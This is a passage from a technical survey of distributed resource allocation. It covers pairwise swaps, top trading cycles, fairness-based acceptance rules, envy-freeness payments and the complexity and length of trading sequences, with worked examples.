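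This rules out the cycle of three traders in which each wants the next one's object but no two want to swap. In that cycle, trader 1 must rank trader 3's object last, trader 2 must rank trader 1's last, and trader 3 must rank trader 2's last. Every object is then ranked last by someone, so none of them can be the middle one, which no trader ranks last.

The same argument works for longer cycles. Suppose no two agents want to swap, but a longer cycle would benefit all its members. In the shortest such cycle, each member prefers only one of the other members' objects to its own, the one it would receive. If a member preferred another as well, the agents could skip some members and form a shorter cycle.

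Let q be an object that some member ranks last among all the objects in the cycle. Let p be the object that q's holder would receive, and let r be the object held by the agent that would receive q. The holder of q ranks the three in the order p, q, r, and the holder of r ranks them q, r, p. So q's holder ranks r last of the three, r's holder ranks p last, and the first member ranks q last. This is impossible if preferences are single-peaked.

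Beynier and colleagues also show that the single-peaked domain is maximal. If agents can have any single-peaked ranking for a given order of the objects, allowing even one other ranking removes the guarantee. With three floors, adding a tenant who likes the top floor best and the middle floor least makes the three-way cycle possible again. As with modular utilities, the condition is not necessary, since swaps also work for some collections of preferences that are not single-peaked.

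Single-peaked preferences are plausible when objects differ in only one respect that matters, such as size. Homes usually differ in several, and even with two dimensions, swaps can fail to reach an optimal allocation. Suppose three people live at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each wants the shortest possible commute. Each works on the straight road between their own house and the next one clockwise, slightly closer to the next one. Everyone therefore prefers the next house to their own, and their own to the third. No two of them will swap, although all three would have shorter commutes if each moved to the next house.

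### Which allocations swaps can reach

The order of the swaps affects which Pareto optimal allocation the agents reach. The five tenants can reach any of four such allocations, depending on who swaps first.

| Outcome | Tenant 1 | Tenant 2 | Tenant 3 | Tenant 4 | Tenant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor 5 | floor 2 | floor 4 | floor 3 | floor 1 |
| B | floor 2 | floor 5 | floor 4 | floor 3 | floor 1 |
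| C | floor 3 | floor 2 | floor 5 | floor 4 | floor 1 |
| D | floor 2 | floor 3 | floor 5 | floor 4 | floor 1 |

Top trading cycles produces outcome A. In outcomes C and D, tenants 3 and 4 both end up worse off than if they had swapped with each other at the start.

With single-peaked preferences, swaps can always reach the result of top trading cycles, however long the cycles are. The members of a top trading cycle can all get their favourite remaining objects by trading with each other. If they swap only among themselves, they must end at an allocation that is Pareto optimal for their group, and the only such allocation gives each member its favourite.

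Outcome B is the result of Crawler, a procedure that Bade designed in 2019 for single-peaked preferences. Crawler lines the agents up by the objects they hold. The first agent from the left whose favourite remaining object is not to its right takes that object and leaves. If the object belonged to someone further left, that owner and everyone between the two each receive the object of their right-hand neighbour. In the example, tenants 3 and 4 first get each other's floors and leave. Tenant 5 then takes floor 1, tenant 1 moves to floor 2 and tenant 2 moves to floor 5.

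Swaps can always reproduce this result too, with the agent that takes its favourite taking part in each swap. Tenant 5 first swaps with tenant 2 to get floor 2, and then with tenant 1 to get floor 1. Each swap benefits both tenants. However, someone still has to work out the right swaps and make sure the agents carry them out in the right order.

Swaps cannot reach some Pareto optimal allocations that would make everyone better off. Beynier and colleagues give an example with three agents, pictured here as friends with T-shirts. Ann has a large, Bob has a medium and Carla has a small. Ann and Bob both rank small first, then medium, then large. Carla ranks medium first, then large, then small. If Ann got the medium, Bob the small and Carla the large, all three would be better off. But Bob will not swap his medium for Ann's large, so the first swap must involve Carla. If Carla swaps with Ann,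 Ann gets her favourite and will not trade again. If Carla swaps with Bob, both get their favourites and Ann keeps the large. So although the theorem guarantees that swaps end at some Pareto optimal allocation, the agents cannot always choose which one.

Crawler is also strategy-proof and Pareto optimal and leaves nobody worse off, so top trading cycles is not the only rule with these properties when preferences are single-peaked. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* reports that Goel and Tamura (2026) found that Ma's uniqueness result holds when the permitted preferences satisfy a "top-two" condition. The result fails for many sets of preferences that violate this condition. The paper also shows that uniqueness fails when some houses are identical, even if the rule must meet several further requirements.

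Other work replaces Pareto optimality with conditions on pairs of agents. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) uses pair efficiency, a condition from Ekici (2024) under which no two agents would both gain by exchanging what the rule gives them. This means that no swaps remain, so pair efficiency is equivalent to Pareto optimality when preferences are single-peaked. *Pair rationality and top trading cycles on single-peaked and single-dipped domains* (Ekici and Yenmez, 2026) studies a related condition, pair rationality. When agents can have any strict preferences, top trading cycles is the only rule that satisfies pair rationality, is strategy-proof and leaves nobody worse off. The same is true for single-dipped preferences, where each agent has a least favourite object and likes others more the further they are from it, but not for single-peaked preferences.

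### How good the outcomes are

To measure what agents lose by relying on swaps, Damamme and colleagues give each agent n points for holding its favourite object, n − 1 for its second choice, and so on down to 1 for its last. They show that when no swaps remain, the agents' total score is always more than half the highest possible.

The proof compares agents in pairs. An agent's points are 1 plus the number of objects it likes less than its own. In any pair, at least one agent likes the other's object less than its own, since otherwise they would swap. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs therefore adds at least one point, so the total is at least n + n(n − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2. The total can be at most n², when every agent has its favourite object.

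No procedure that leaves everyone at least as well off as at the start can guarantee a larger share. In one of Damamme and colleagues' examples, agent 1 starts with its first choice, agent 2 with its second, and so on. With ten agents, the total is 55. Another allocation gives nine agents their first choice and agent 1 its second, for a total of 99, but agent 1 would refuse it. The starting allocation is already Pareto optimal, so longer cycles would not help.

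In another example, the loss comes from limiting deals to swaps. With 101 agents, everyone can be left with their 51st choice and no two agents willing to swap, even though another allocation would give everyone their first choice.

The worst-off agent has no comparable protection. In the ten-agent example, agent 10 has its last choice, although the other allocation would give every agent its first or second choice.

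Swaps do much better in simulations than in these worst cases. Damamme and colleagues let random pairs of agents meet and swap if both gained, and averaged the results over 2,000 runs for each market size. The total was above 90% of the maximum when preferences were random, and above 95% when they were single-peaked. Handing out the objects at random would achieve a little over half the maximum. Also allowing deals among three agents added only about one percentage point when preferences were random, and made no significant difference when they were single-peaked.

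However, swaps often failed to reach a Pareto optimal allocation. With random preferences, they reached one in about 75% of runs with 10 agents, about 50% with 14, and almost none with 30 or more. In a large market, some group of agents can nearly always improve further, but the high totals suggest that the agents have little left to gain.

Real preferences often overlap more than random ones, and when people want the same things, those who already have them are unlikely to trade. Damamme and colleagues also tested swaps using people's actual rankings of seven kinds of sushi and nine T-shirts. Swaps reached a Pareto optimal allocation more often than with random preferences, but the totals were lower, at about 82% of the maximum for sushi and 92% for T-shirts. The rule that nobody may end up worse off by itself limits the total to 87% for sushi and 97% for T-shirts, which explains most of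 the shortfall for sushi but less than half of it for T-shirts.

In simulations with single-peaked preferences, Beynier and colleagues found that the order of the swaps hardly affected the agents' total points but could greatly affect the worst-off agent's. When they drew each agent's favourite uniformly from all the objects, the worst-off agent typically got about half the points that the fairest allocation would have given it. When agents with the lowest-ranked objects had priority in trading, the worst-off agent came close to the best possible result. This priority rule requires someone to know how highly each agent ranks its current object, which reduces the independence that makes swaps attractive.

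Judging how well exchanges work in practice is harder because we rarely know what people wanted. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) studies what we can infer if we see only who had which home before and after a round of exchanges. An outcome passes the test if some permissible set of preferences would make the final allocation Pareto optimal and leave nobody worse off. If any preferences were permissible, every outcome would pass, since each tenant might like their final home best. We can therefore detect a missed opportunity from the data only if we assume something about preferences.

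### When planning the swaps is hard

If preferences are not single-peaked, some sequences of swaps may reach a Pareto optimal allocation while others stop before reaching one. Brandt and Wilczynski proved that deciding whether at least one sequence succeeds is NP-complete, which means that the problem is NP-hard but a successful sequence is easy to check once found. Deciding whether all sequences succeed is co-NP-complete, which is similarly hard, but in this case a failed sequence is easy to check.

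The proof of the first result translates a logic puzzle into a housing market. The puzzle is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. In the market, a special object has to travel along a chain of agents, one for each clause. To receive it, each agent must offer an object that stands for a way of making its clause true. Other agents supply these objects, but their preferences prevent them from supplying both "true" and "false" for the same variable. Everyone can get their favourite object only if the special object reaches the end of the chain, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution.

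Damamme and colleagues proved that deciding whether swaps can achieve a given number of points, either in total or for the worst-off agent, is also NP-complete. Yet a central planner can easily compute the allocation with the most points, even when nobody is allowed to end up worse off than at the start. The difficulty comes from having to reach that allocation through swaps that both sides accept. If a planner is available, assigning the objects directly therefore makes more sense than planning a sequence of swaps. Without a planner, the agents may do better to swap as opportunities arise, which worked well in the simulations.

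### Swapping partners instead of objects

Brandt and Wilczynski also study markets in which agents are matched with each other. In a marriage market, the agents form two groups of equal size, and each agent has a partner from the other group. In a roommate market, any two agents can be partners. A swap now affects four agents, and there are several possible rules for who has to agree.

If only the two agents who exchange partners have to gain, swapping may never end. Suppose Ann prefers Carl to Dan, Beth prefers Dan to Carl, Carl prefers Beth to Ann, and Dan prefers Ann to Beth. If Ann is with Dan and Beth is with Carl, the women want to exchange partners. After they do, the men want to exchange back. These preferences are single-peaked, as any ranking of two options is, so the guarantee for housing markets does not carry over. But if swapping does stop and preferences are single-peaked,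 the matching is Pareto optimal.

Two other restrictions on preferences can help. Preferences are globally ranked if a single ranking of all possible pairs determines everyone's preferences, for example when partners care only about the profit they would make together. A stronger condition is that every agent has a position on a line and prefers closer partners. For example, office workers who share a thermostat might prefer colleagues whose ideal temperature is close to their own. The table shows whether swaps always end in a Pareto optimal matching. The answers are the same for marriage and roommate markets.

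| Who has to gain | Single-peaked | Globally ranked | Positions on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two agents who exchange partners | No, swapping may never end. | No, it ends but may stop too early. | Yes |
| Two agents who form a new pair | No, swapping may never end. | Yes | Yes |
| All four agents | No, it ends but may stop too early. | No, it ends but may stop too early. | No, it ends but may stop too early. |

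In the second row, two agents leave their partners for each other, and the partners they leave then form a pair. Those partners need not agree to the swap, but this rule gives the best guarantees. If all four agents must gain, no swap makes anyone worse off and swapping always ends. But this requirement blocks so many swaps that the final matching may not be Pareto optimal, even when preferences are based on positions on a line.

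### Swaps between neighbours in a network

So far, any two agents could swap. *Object Allocation via Swaps along a Social Network* (Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski, 2017) considers agents who can trade only with their neighbours in a network, such as people they know.

This restriction can block a Pareto optimal outcome even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose Ann has a small T-shirt and wants a large one, while Carla has a large one and wants a small one. They don't know each other, but both know Bob, who has a medium and likes it best. Ann and Carla would both accept the medium as a step towards what they want, but Bob will not give it up.

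Gourvès and colleagues therefore look for allocations that are Pareto efficient among those that swaps can reach. Reaching one can require an agent to delay getting its favourite object. In their example, the network is a star, with one agent in the centre and all the others connected only to it. If the central agent immediately swaps for its favourite object, trading stops, but if it first accepts a series of other objects, each better than the last, every agent ends up with its favourite.

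The paper raises two other questions: whether a given agent can obtain a given object, and whether swaps can reach a given allocation of all the objects. The table combines the paper's answers with later results. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-hard.

| Network | Can this agent get this object? | Can swaps reach this allocation? | Finding an efficient reachable allocation |
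|---|---|---|---|
| Star | easy | easy | easy |
| Path (agents in a line) | easy | easy | easy |
| Tree (no loops) | hard | easy | unresolved in 2021 |
| Complete (everyone connected) | hard | hard | hard |

Stars are easy because each outer agent can trade at most once. After swapping with the centre, it holds an object that the centre gave up for a better one and will not take back. A sequence of swaps is therefore an ordered list of the outer agents that the centre trades with. To find an efficient allocation, the centre goes through the objects it prefers to its own, from least to most preferred, and swaps whenever the other agent agrees.

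On a path, an object that moves in one direction can never turn back, since an agent that has given it up will not accept it again. We can therefore find an efficient allocation by letting the agent at one end choose the best object it can reach, moving that object straight to the agent, and repeating with the remaining agents. Deciding whether an agent in the middle can get a particular object is harder, because objects may have to arrive from both sides. Gourvès and colleagues left this problem open, and Bentert, Chen and colleagues (2019) solved it with a polynomial-time algorithm in *Good Things Come to Those Who Swap Objects on Paths*.

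On a tree, checking whether swaps can reach a whole allocation is easier than checking whether one agent can get a particular object. A tree has only one route between any two agents, so the target allocation determines the route each object must take. The algorithm moves objects along these routes, swapping two neighbours' objects whenever each has to pass to the other neighbour. It reports that the allocation is unreachable if an agent would refuse one of these swaps, or if no such swap is available before every object has arrived. If we specify only one object's destination, we have to decide where all the others should go, and there may be far too many combinations to try.

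Connecting more agents allows more swaps but does not make them easier to plan. Bentert and colleagues showed that deciding whether an agent can get a particular object is hard on complete networks, even if no agent prefers more than three objects to its original one. If the limit is two, an algorithm can solve the problem in linear time on any network. Brandt and Wilczynski showed that deciding whether swaps can reach a given allocation is also hard on complete networks. Their proof implies that finding an efficient reachable allocation is hard as well, because any method that finds one could also determine whether everyone can get their favourite object.

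Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2021), in *Object Allocation Over a Network of Objects*, study a variant in which the network connects the objects, so that two agents can swap only if the objects they hold are adjacent. Every problem known to be easy or hard in the original model has the same difficulty in this one. They also show how to find an efficient reachable allocation on generalised stars, in which several paths meet at a centre. This case was still open for networks of agents.

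*Object Reachability via Swaps under Strict and Weak Preferences* (Huang and Xiao, 2019) also allows agents to be indifferent between objects. A swap is then allowed if it leaves neither agent worse off, so the limit on the number of swaps no longer applies.

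## Acceptance rules based on fairness

Agents that trade only for their own benefit may leave one of them very badly off, like the agent left with its last choice in the earlier ten-agent housing market. To prevent this, a designer can program agents to follow a fairness rule when accepting deals, even if some agents lose by it. For example, the joint owners of a satellite might agree to such a rule. Endriss and colleagues argue that the agents would still be autonomous, since an agent can make its own decisions while following rules it accepted when it joined the group.

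### Helping the worst-off agent

To maximise egalitarian welfare, we might want agents to accept exactly those deals that raise the lowest utility in the group. A local rule cannot identify these deals because it considers only the agents involved. Suppose a third agent is present for the earlier deal, which lowers agent 1's utility from 5 to 2 and raises agent 2's from 1 to 3. If the third agent has a utility of 4, the lowest utility in the group rises from 1 to 2. If the third agent has a utility of 0, the lowest stays at 0. The utilities of agents 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so a local rule must either accept the deal in both or reject it in both.

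Endriss and colleagues therefore call a deal equitable if it raises the lowest utility among only the agents involved. The deal between agents 1 and 2 is equitable, whatever the third agent has. Agent 1 accepts a loss of 3 without compensation, which it would never do under the earlier rules.

The Pigou-Dalton transfer is an older notion of a fair deal from economics. It involves two agents, leaves the sum of their utilities unchanged and reduces the difference between their utilities. Every such transfer is equitable, because the poorer agent gains and the richer one stays above the poorer one's old level. But Endriss and colleagues give an example in which agents that accept only Pigou-Dalton transfers stop before they reach an optimal allocation.

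| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| r₁ | 3 | 5 |
| r₂ | 12 | 7 |
| r₁ and r₂ | 15 | 17 |

Agent 1 starts with r₁ and agent 2 with r₂, so their utilities are 3 and 7. A swap would change these to 12 and 5. This is an equitable deal, because the lower utility rises from 3 to 5, but it widens the gap from 4 to 7. The gap would be even wider if one agent had both resources, so no Pigou-Dalton transfer is possible. This would be true even if the rule allowed the sum to rise, because it would still require a smaller gap.

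### Why equitable deals reach the highest egalitarian welfare

Endriss and colleagues prove that any sequence of equitable deals eventually ends at an allocation with the highest egalitarian welfare, provided that deals can involve any number of agents and resources. Egalitarian welfare may not rise with every deal, because an equitable deal between two well-off agents leaves the worst-off agent's utility unchanged. To show that trading ends, the proof uses a finer comparison called the leximin ordering. We list each allocation's utilities from lowest to highest and find the first position where the lists differ. The allocation with the larger number there ranks higher. For example, utilities of 2, 4 and 4 rank above 2, 3 and 9.

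Every equitable deal leads to a higher-ranked allocation. Let α be the lowest utility among the participants before the deal. Agents with less than α take no part, so their utilities stay the same. All participants end up above α, and at least one of them was at α before. The new list therefore starts with the same numbers below α but has fewer entries equal to α, so it ranks higher. The agents can never return to an earlier allocation, and trading must end.

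Suppose some allocation A′ has higher egalitarian welfare than the current allocation A. Every agent with the lowest utility in A is better off in A′, so all of them take part in the move from A to A′. Before the move, the lowest utility among the participants is the lowest in the whole group, and afterwards every participant has more than that. The move is therefore equitable, so trading cannot end at A.

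Agents may keep trading after the lowest utility is as high as it can be. In another of Endriss and colleagues' examples, three agents have utilities of 0, 6 and 9.5. The richest agent passes a resource to the poorest, changing the utilities to 5, 6 and 8.5. No allocation gives the poorest agent more than 5, but the richest can still pass its other resource to the middle agent, changing the utilities to 5, 6.5 and 8. The agents would have to look beyond the participants in that second deal to know that they could have stopped before it.

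The final allocation can also be wasteful. Suppose Ann's bicycle pump from the earlier example, worth nothing to her and 5 to Bob, is the only item. Giving it to him is not an equitable deal, because the lower of their utilities stays at 0. The agents can avoid this waste by applying the leximin ordering to the participants' utilities. Ann and Bob would then accept the deal, because 0 and 5 rank above 0 and 0. This rule is also local, since agents whose utilities stay the same never affect which of two allocations ranks higher.

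Equitable deals may have to be complicated. The 0-or-1 construction from the earlier necessity theorems shows that any deal that does not split into deals among separate groups can be indispensable. Complicated deals can be necessary even when utilities are additive and each item is worth 0 or 1, although one-item deals without payments maximise total welfare for such utilities. Suppose Ann needs a drill and a saw, Bob needs the drill and a ladder, and Carla needs only the ladder. Ann has the drill and the saw, Bob has the ladder, and Carla has nothing, so their utilities are 2, 1 and 0. If Ann gives the drill to Bob and Bob gives the ladder to Carla, everyone has a utility of 1. No deal between two of them is equitable. Carla needs Bob's ladder, but giving it to her would leave Bob with 0. An equitable deal between Ann and Bob would have to give each of them two useful tools, but they have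 only three tools between them.

### Lorenz optimality

Lorenz domination combines egalitarian and total welfare. An allocation A′ Lorenz dominates A if, for every k from 1 to n, the k lowest utilities in A′ add up to at least as much as the k lowest in A, and to strictly more for at least one k. The sum for k = 1 is egalitarian welfare, and the sum for k = n is total welfare. An allocation is Lorenz optimal if no other allocation dominates it.

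Cooperatively rational deals and Pigou-Dalton transfers always lead to an allocation that Lorenz dominates the one before. Agents could make any Lorenz improvement through a sequence of such steps if every distribution of utility were possible, but they may not be able to when resources are indivisible. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, agent 3 has two resources, which it values at 10 together and at 1 each separately. Agents 1 and 2 each value one resource at 6 and the other at 1, but they have different favourites. The utilities are 0, 0 and 10. Giving agents 1 and 2 their favourites would change the utilities, listed from lowest to highest, to 0, 6 and 6. A Pigou-Dalton transfer to 0, 4 and 6 would be a step towards this, but no allocation produces those utilities. Any deal between two agents reduces the total to 7 or less, so only a deal among all three can bring about a Lorenz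 improvement.

Endriss and colleagues also claim to prove that, when utilities are additive and each item is worth 0 or 1, one-item deals that are either cooperatively rational or Pigou-Dalton transfers always lead to a Lorenz optimal allocation. This is true for two agents but false for three, and Ann, Bob and Carla's tools are a counterexample. Their utilities are 2, 1 and 0, which 1, 1 and 1 would Lorenz dominate, but no permitted deal remains. If Ann gives Bob the drill, their utilities change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2, so the gap stays the same. The gap between Bob and Carla also stays the same if he gives her the ladder. The published proof fails because moving an item from a richer agent to a poorer one narrows the gap only if their utilities differ by at least 2.

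The theorem holds if chains of any length are allowed. In a chain, each agent passes the next one an item that both of them want, so only the first agent loses and only the last one gains. Suppose total welfare is already at its maximum but another allocation Lorenz dominates the current one. The changes between the two allocations break down into chains and closed loops, and loops leave all utilities unchanged. At least one chain must start with an agent whose utility is at least 2 higher than that of the agent at its end, because otherwise the changes could not make the distribution more equal. Carrying out that chain narrows the gap between these two agents.

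### Raising the product of utilities

Another way to balance fairness and efficiency is to multiply the agents' utilities. The product is known as Nash welfare. Ramezani and Endriss, in *Nash Social Welfare in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, compare it with other measures for two agents. Total welfare ranks utilities of 100 and 1 above 50 and 50, while the product ranks 50 and 50 higher. Egalitarian welfare ranks 25 and 25 above 24 and 76, while the product ranks 24 and 76 higher. Changing the scale of one agent's utilities doesn't change how the product ranks allocations. For example, if we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 100, every product becomes 100 times larger.

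Ramezani and Endriss call a deal a Nash deal if it raises the product of the participants' utilities. They assume that all utilities are positive. Since a deal doesn't change the bystanders' utilities, it is a Nash deal exactly when it raises the product for the whole group. Any sequence of unrestricted Nash deals therefore ends at the highest possible product. Without the assumption, a single bystander with a utility of 0 would keep the group's product at 0 even if the participants' product rose. The rule requires participants to tell each other their utilities, and they may have reason to lie.

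Simple Nash deals may not reach the highest product of utilities even when utilities are modular, the case in which one-item deals with payments maximise total welfare. Suppose three agents sit in a circle with one item each. An agent's utility is 0.1 if it has nothing, 2 if it has only its own item, 3 if it has only its left-hand neighbour's item and 4.9 if it has both. The third item adds nothing. The product of utilities is 8 at the start, and it would be 27 if everyone received their left-hand neighbour's item. In any other allocation, someone has a utility of 0.1 and the product is at most 0.1 × 3 × 4.9 = 1.47. The only Nash deal therefore involves all three agents. Ramezani and Endriss prove that the same can happen with any number of agents, provided there are at least as many items.

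An item's contribution to the product of utilities is not fixed, unlike its contribution to total welfare. A modular agent always loses the same amount of utility by giving up a particular item, but the effect on the product is much greater if the agent has little else.

### Envy

An envy-free allocation, in which no agent prefers another's bundle, may not exist, for example when two agents both want the only resource. An envy-free allocation can also be inefficient. Suppose two agents both value r₁ at 1, r₂ at 2 and the pair at 0. If one agent has both resources, neither envies the other. Both would be better off with one resource each, but then the agent with r₁ would envy the agent with r₂.

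No local rule can identify the deals that reduce envy, because a deal can make a bystander envious. If Ann sells Bob a bicycle, Carla may now envy Bob. Whether she does depends on her preferences, which a local rule does not use.

Envy-freeness is easier to achieve with payments if envy takes money into account, so that an agent envies another only if it would prefer the other's bundle and payments to its own. With quasi-linear preferences, any allocation with the highest total welfare can then be made envy-free with suitable payments. However, agents that insist on gaining from every deal may never agree to those payments. In the earlier example with one resource, worth 4 to its owner and 7 to the buyer, only a price between 2 and 3.50 prevents envy. If the price were higher, the buyer would rather have the owner's money than the resource at that price, and if it were lower, the owner would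 rather be the buyer. But the owner wants more than 4 for the resource, so it would refuse any price in that range.

Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2007), in *Reaching Envy-free States in Distributed Negotiation Settings*, solve this problem with a payment before trading starts. Each agent i pays

uᵢ(A₀) − sw(A₀)/n,

where A₀ is the initial allocation. In other words, each agent pays the full value of its initial bundle and receives an equal share of total welfare. Everyone then has the same utility, including money. From then on, all agents share the gain from each deal equally, as in the global split described earlier, so they remain equally well off.

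In the example, the owner first pays the buyer 2 and then sells the resource for 5.50, a price that gives each of them half of the gain of 3. The buyer has paid 3.50 overall. Both end up with a utility of 3.50, and neither envies the other.

This method always leads to an allocation that is envy-free and has the highest total welfare if utilities are supermodular. Supermodular utilities allow complements but not substitutes, so having other items never makes an item less valuable to an agent. To see why, suppose that at the end of trading agent i valued agent j's bundle more than j did. The bundle would be worth no less to i when added to what i already has, so moving it to i would raise total welfare. This is impossible because total welfare is already at its maximum. So i values j's bundle no more than j does, and since everyone has the same overall utility, i would be no better off in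 j's place. If utilities are additive, one-item deals are enough.

The initial payment is the main weakness of this method. The owner in the example starts with a utility of 4 and ends with 3.50, so it would do better not to take part. *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, a later paper by Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, assumes that the initial allocation is random, so nobody has a right to what they start with. This makes the payment reasonable for sharing out common property, but not for trade between existing owners.

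### How far the envy result extends

The later paper also shows that supermodular utilities are the largest class for which these payments always work. Suppose agent 1 needs only one of two bicycles, so it values either one, or both together, at 6. Agent 2 values the first at 3, the second at 4, and both at 7. Total welfare is highest, at 10, when agent 1 has the first bicycle and agent 2 has the second. To give each agent a utility of 5, the payments transfer 1 from agent 1 to agent 2. Agent 1 then envies agent 2, because it would have a utility of 7 in agent 2's place. The equal division causes this envy, since there would be none if agent 2 paid agent 1 up to 0.50 instead.

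No other payment scheme of a similar kind gives the same guarantee for all supermodular utilities. When all agents have the same preferences, they can avoid envy only if they end up equally well off. If payments depend only on how much each participant gains or loses, agents can't adjust the payments for the last deal, because they can't tell which deal is last. They must therefore be equally well off after every deal, which requires the initial payment and the global split.

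Proportionality is a weaker standard of fairness that requires each of n agents to end up with at least 1/n of the value it places on all the items together. The later paper achieves this for a much wider range of preferences by adapting a procedure that the mathematician Bronisław Knaster proposed in the 1940s. The agents still share the gain from each deal equally, but in the initial payment each agent now pays the amount by which the value of its initial bundle exceeds its proportional share, or receives the shortfall. The agents then divide the total surplus or deficit equally.

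The table compares the two methods for the earlier example with three agents and four items, where the highest total is 20.

| Agent | Proportional share | Final utility with Knaster's payments | Final utility with equalising payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.78 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 8.44 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 5.78 | 6.67 |

With Knaster's payments, agents 1 and 3 envy agent 2, which ends up with no items but 8.44 in money. Deals can achieve proportionality well before they reach the optimum. In this example, proportionality requires a total of only 12.67, and a first swap between agents 1 and 2 raises the total from 8 to 13.

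In the paper's next setting, agents form a network and can see and trade only with their neighbours. A deal may involve more than two agents only if they are all neighbours of each other. With supermodular utilities and the equalising payments, trading always ends with nobody envying a neighbour, but total welfare can be very low. For example, an item worth 1 to its owner and 100 to another agent stays with its owner if the two are connected only through someone who has no use for it. An agent may also prefer the position of someone it cannot see. In a version of the four-item example, agents 2 and 3 are connected only through agent 1, and all three end up with a utility of 6. Agent 3 would have a utility of 8 in agent 2's place but cannot see what agent 2 has. Although only neighbours can trade, the payments give agents anywhere in the network a share of the gain from every deal.

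### Envy in simulations

To measure how much envy remains without the initial payment, Chevaleyre and colleagues simulated 20 agents with additive utilities. Each agent gave 50 randomly chosen items values between 1 and 100, and the rest a value of zero. The agents made individually rational one-item deals until no such deal was left. At the start, an average of 19 agents envied someone. In a typical run with 150 items, trading ended after about 320 deals with almost no envy left.

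Total envy did not fall with every deal, because a deal can make other agents more envious of one of the two that made it. With additive utilities and a local split, the envy between those two always falls, because each agent values the other's bundle and money less by exactly the amount it gains from the deal.

The researchers varied the number of items from 50 to 500 and averaged the results over 100 runs for each number. The more items there were, the fewer agents remained envious, and with many items envy almost disappeared. The global split left less envy than the local one. Envy fell partly because each agent values about five items at 90 or more, and with 500 items, few other agents are likely to want those five as much. Agents that all wanted the same items would not have this advantage.

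### Keeping every step fair

Without payments, agents can still aim for a nearly envy-free allocation, where removing one item from an envied bundle would end the envy. Frank and Suksompong (2026), in *Reconfiguration in Fair Division Revisited*, note that with additive utilities, an allocation with the highest Nash welfare has this property. If everyone starts with something they value, the product of utilities is already positive, so unrestricted Nash deals lead to such an allocation. In *Distributed local search for minimizing envy*, by Netzer and Meisels (2013), agents try to reduce envy directly by negotiating transfers of single items and looking for cycles of envy to eliminate. If Ann envies Bob, Bob envies Carla and Carla envies Ann, each can take the bundle they envy, and all three are better off. Yuen, Igarashi and colleagues (2024), in *Reforming an Unfair Allocation by Exchanging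 Goods*, study when exchanges can turn an unfair allocation into a nearly envy-free one.

These methods may pass through unfair allocations before reaching a fair one. Igarashi and colleagues require every intermediate allocation to be nearly envy-free, but allow exchanges that benefit no one. Under this rule, there may be no path between two fair allocations, even with only two agents. If each agent has the same number of items in both allocations, a path always exists when the two agents have the same additive utilities or when every item is worth 0 or 1 to each agent.

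Frank and Suksompong show that loosening the standard for intermediate allocations does not solve the problem. Even if we allow allocations in which up to k items must be removed to end the envy, some pairs of nearly envy-free allocations remain unconnected, however large k is.

With three agents, a path may not exist even if they all have the same utilities and nobody envies anyone at the start or the end. In the smallest case of Frank and Suksompong's construction, agent 1 has items worth 7 and 3, agent 2 has two items worth 5 each, and agent 3 has ten items worth 1 each. The goal is for agents 1 and 2 to trade bundles, but every possible first step is too unfair. If they exchange one item each, one of them is left with only 8, while agent 3's bundle is worth 9 even without one of its items. If agent 1 or 2 instead exchanges an item with agent 3, that agent is also left with 8 or less,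 and agent 3's bundle is still worth 9 without its best item.

One-item transfers solve this problem. Agent 3 first lends agent 1 an item worth 1, which leaves the agents with 11, 10 and 9. Agents 1 and 2 then exchange the 7 for a 5, and the 3 for the other 5, before agent 1 returns the borrowed item. Every allocation along the way is nearly envy-free, because agent 3's bundle is now worth only 8 without one of its items. Frank and Suksompong prove that if both transfers and exchanges are allowed, a path always exists when all agents have the same additive utilities. When items are worth 0 or 1 but agents may want different ones, a path may still not exist with five or more agents. In that case, transfers alone are enough if we accept allocations where removing two items ends the envy.

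Paths are also easier to find between allocations that agents reach by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item, once each per round. If each agent has the same number of items in both allocations, exchanges can connect them so that, at every step, removing at most two items is enough to end any envy. If the number of items is a multiple of the number of agents, removing one item is always enough.

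A stricter rule works well when each agent has a single item and some items are unassigned. In *Reforming an Envy-Free Matching* (Ito, Iwamasa and colleagues, 2022), an agent may exchange its item for an unassigned one it prefers, but only if nobody envies anyone afterwards. Each step makes one agent better off and none worse off. Ito and colleagues prove that every sequence of such steps from a given starting point ends at the same allocation.

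## How many deals are needed and how hard it is to find a path

The convergence theorems guarantee that trading ends in an optimal allocation, but not that it ends soon. *On the Communication Complexity of Multilateral Trading* (Endriss and Maudet, 2005) works out how many deals agents may make before they reach that allocation. The table shows the results for n agents and m resources, with the numbers for three agents and four resources in brackets. The last column assumes that the agents choose their deals as well as possible but start from the worst allocation.

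| Setting | Longest sequence | Shortest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted deals with payments | nᵐ − 1 (80) | 1 |
| Unrestricted deals without payments | fewer than n(2ᵐ − 1) (fewer than 45) | 1 |
| One-item deals with payments, additive utilities | m(n − 1) (8) | m (4) |
| One-item deals without payments, 0-1 utilities | m (4) | m (4) |

### Why sequences can be so long

As shown earlier, agents that trade with payments can visit each of the nᵐ allocations at most once. They can visit all of them if no two allocations have the same total value. Suppose agent 1 values four items at 0 each, agent 2 values them at 1, 3, 9 and 27, and agent 3 values each at twice what agent 2 does. Each allocation's total is then a four-digit number in base 3, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2 depending on who has the corresponding item. The 81 allocations therefore have totals from 0 to 80, each exactly once.

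If agent 1 starts with everything and the agents always take the smallest improvement, each deal raises the total by 1, so they need 80 deals. Agent 1 could instead sell everything to agent 3 in one cluster deal. With twenty items and preferences of the same kind, the longest sequence has about 3.5 billion deals.

These utilities are additive, so one-item deals are also enough to reach the optimum, and they take at most eight steps. Each deal passes an item to an agent that values it more, so no item can return to an agent that has sold it, and each of the four items moves at most twice. Restricting the agents to simple deals therefore helps here, because it rules out the tiny improvements that make the longest sequence so long. In the earlier example with three agents and three additive items, the limit was six deals and the agents made five. Three would have been enough if each item had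 gone straight to the agent that valued it most.

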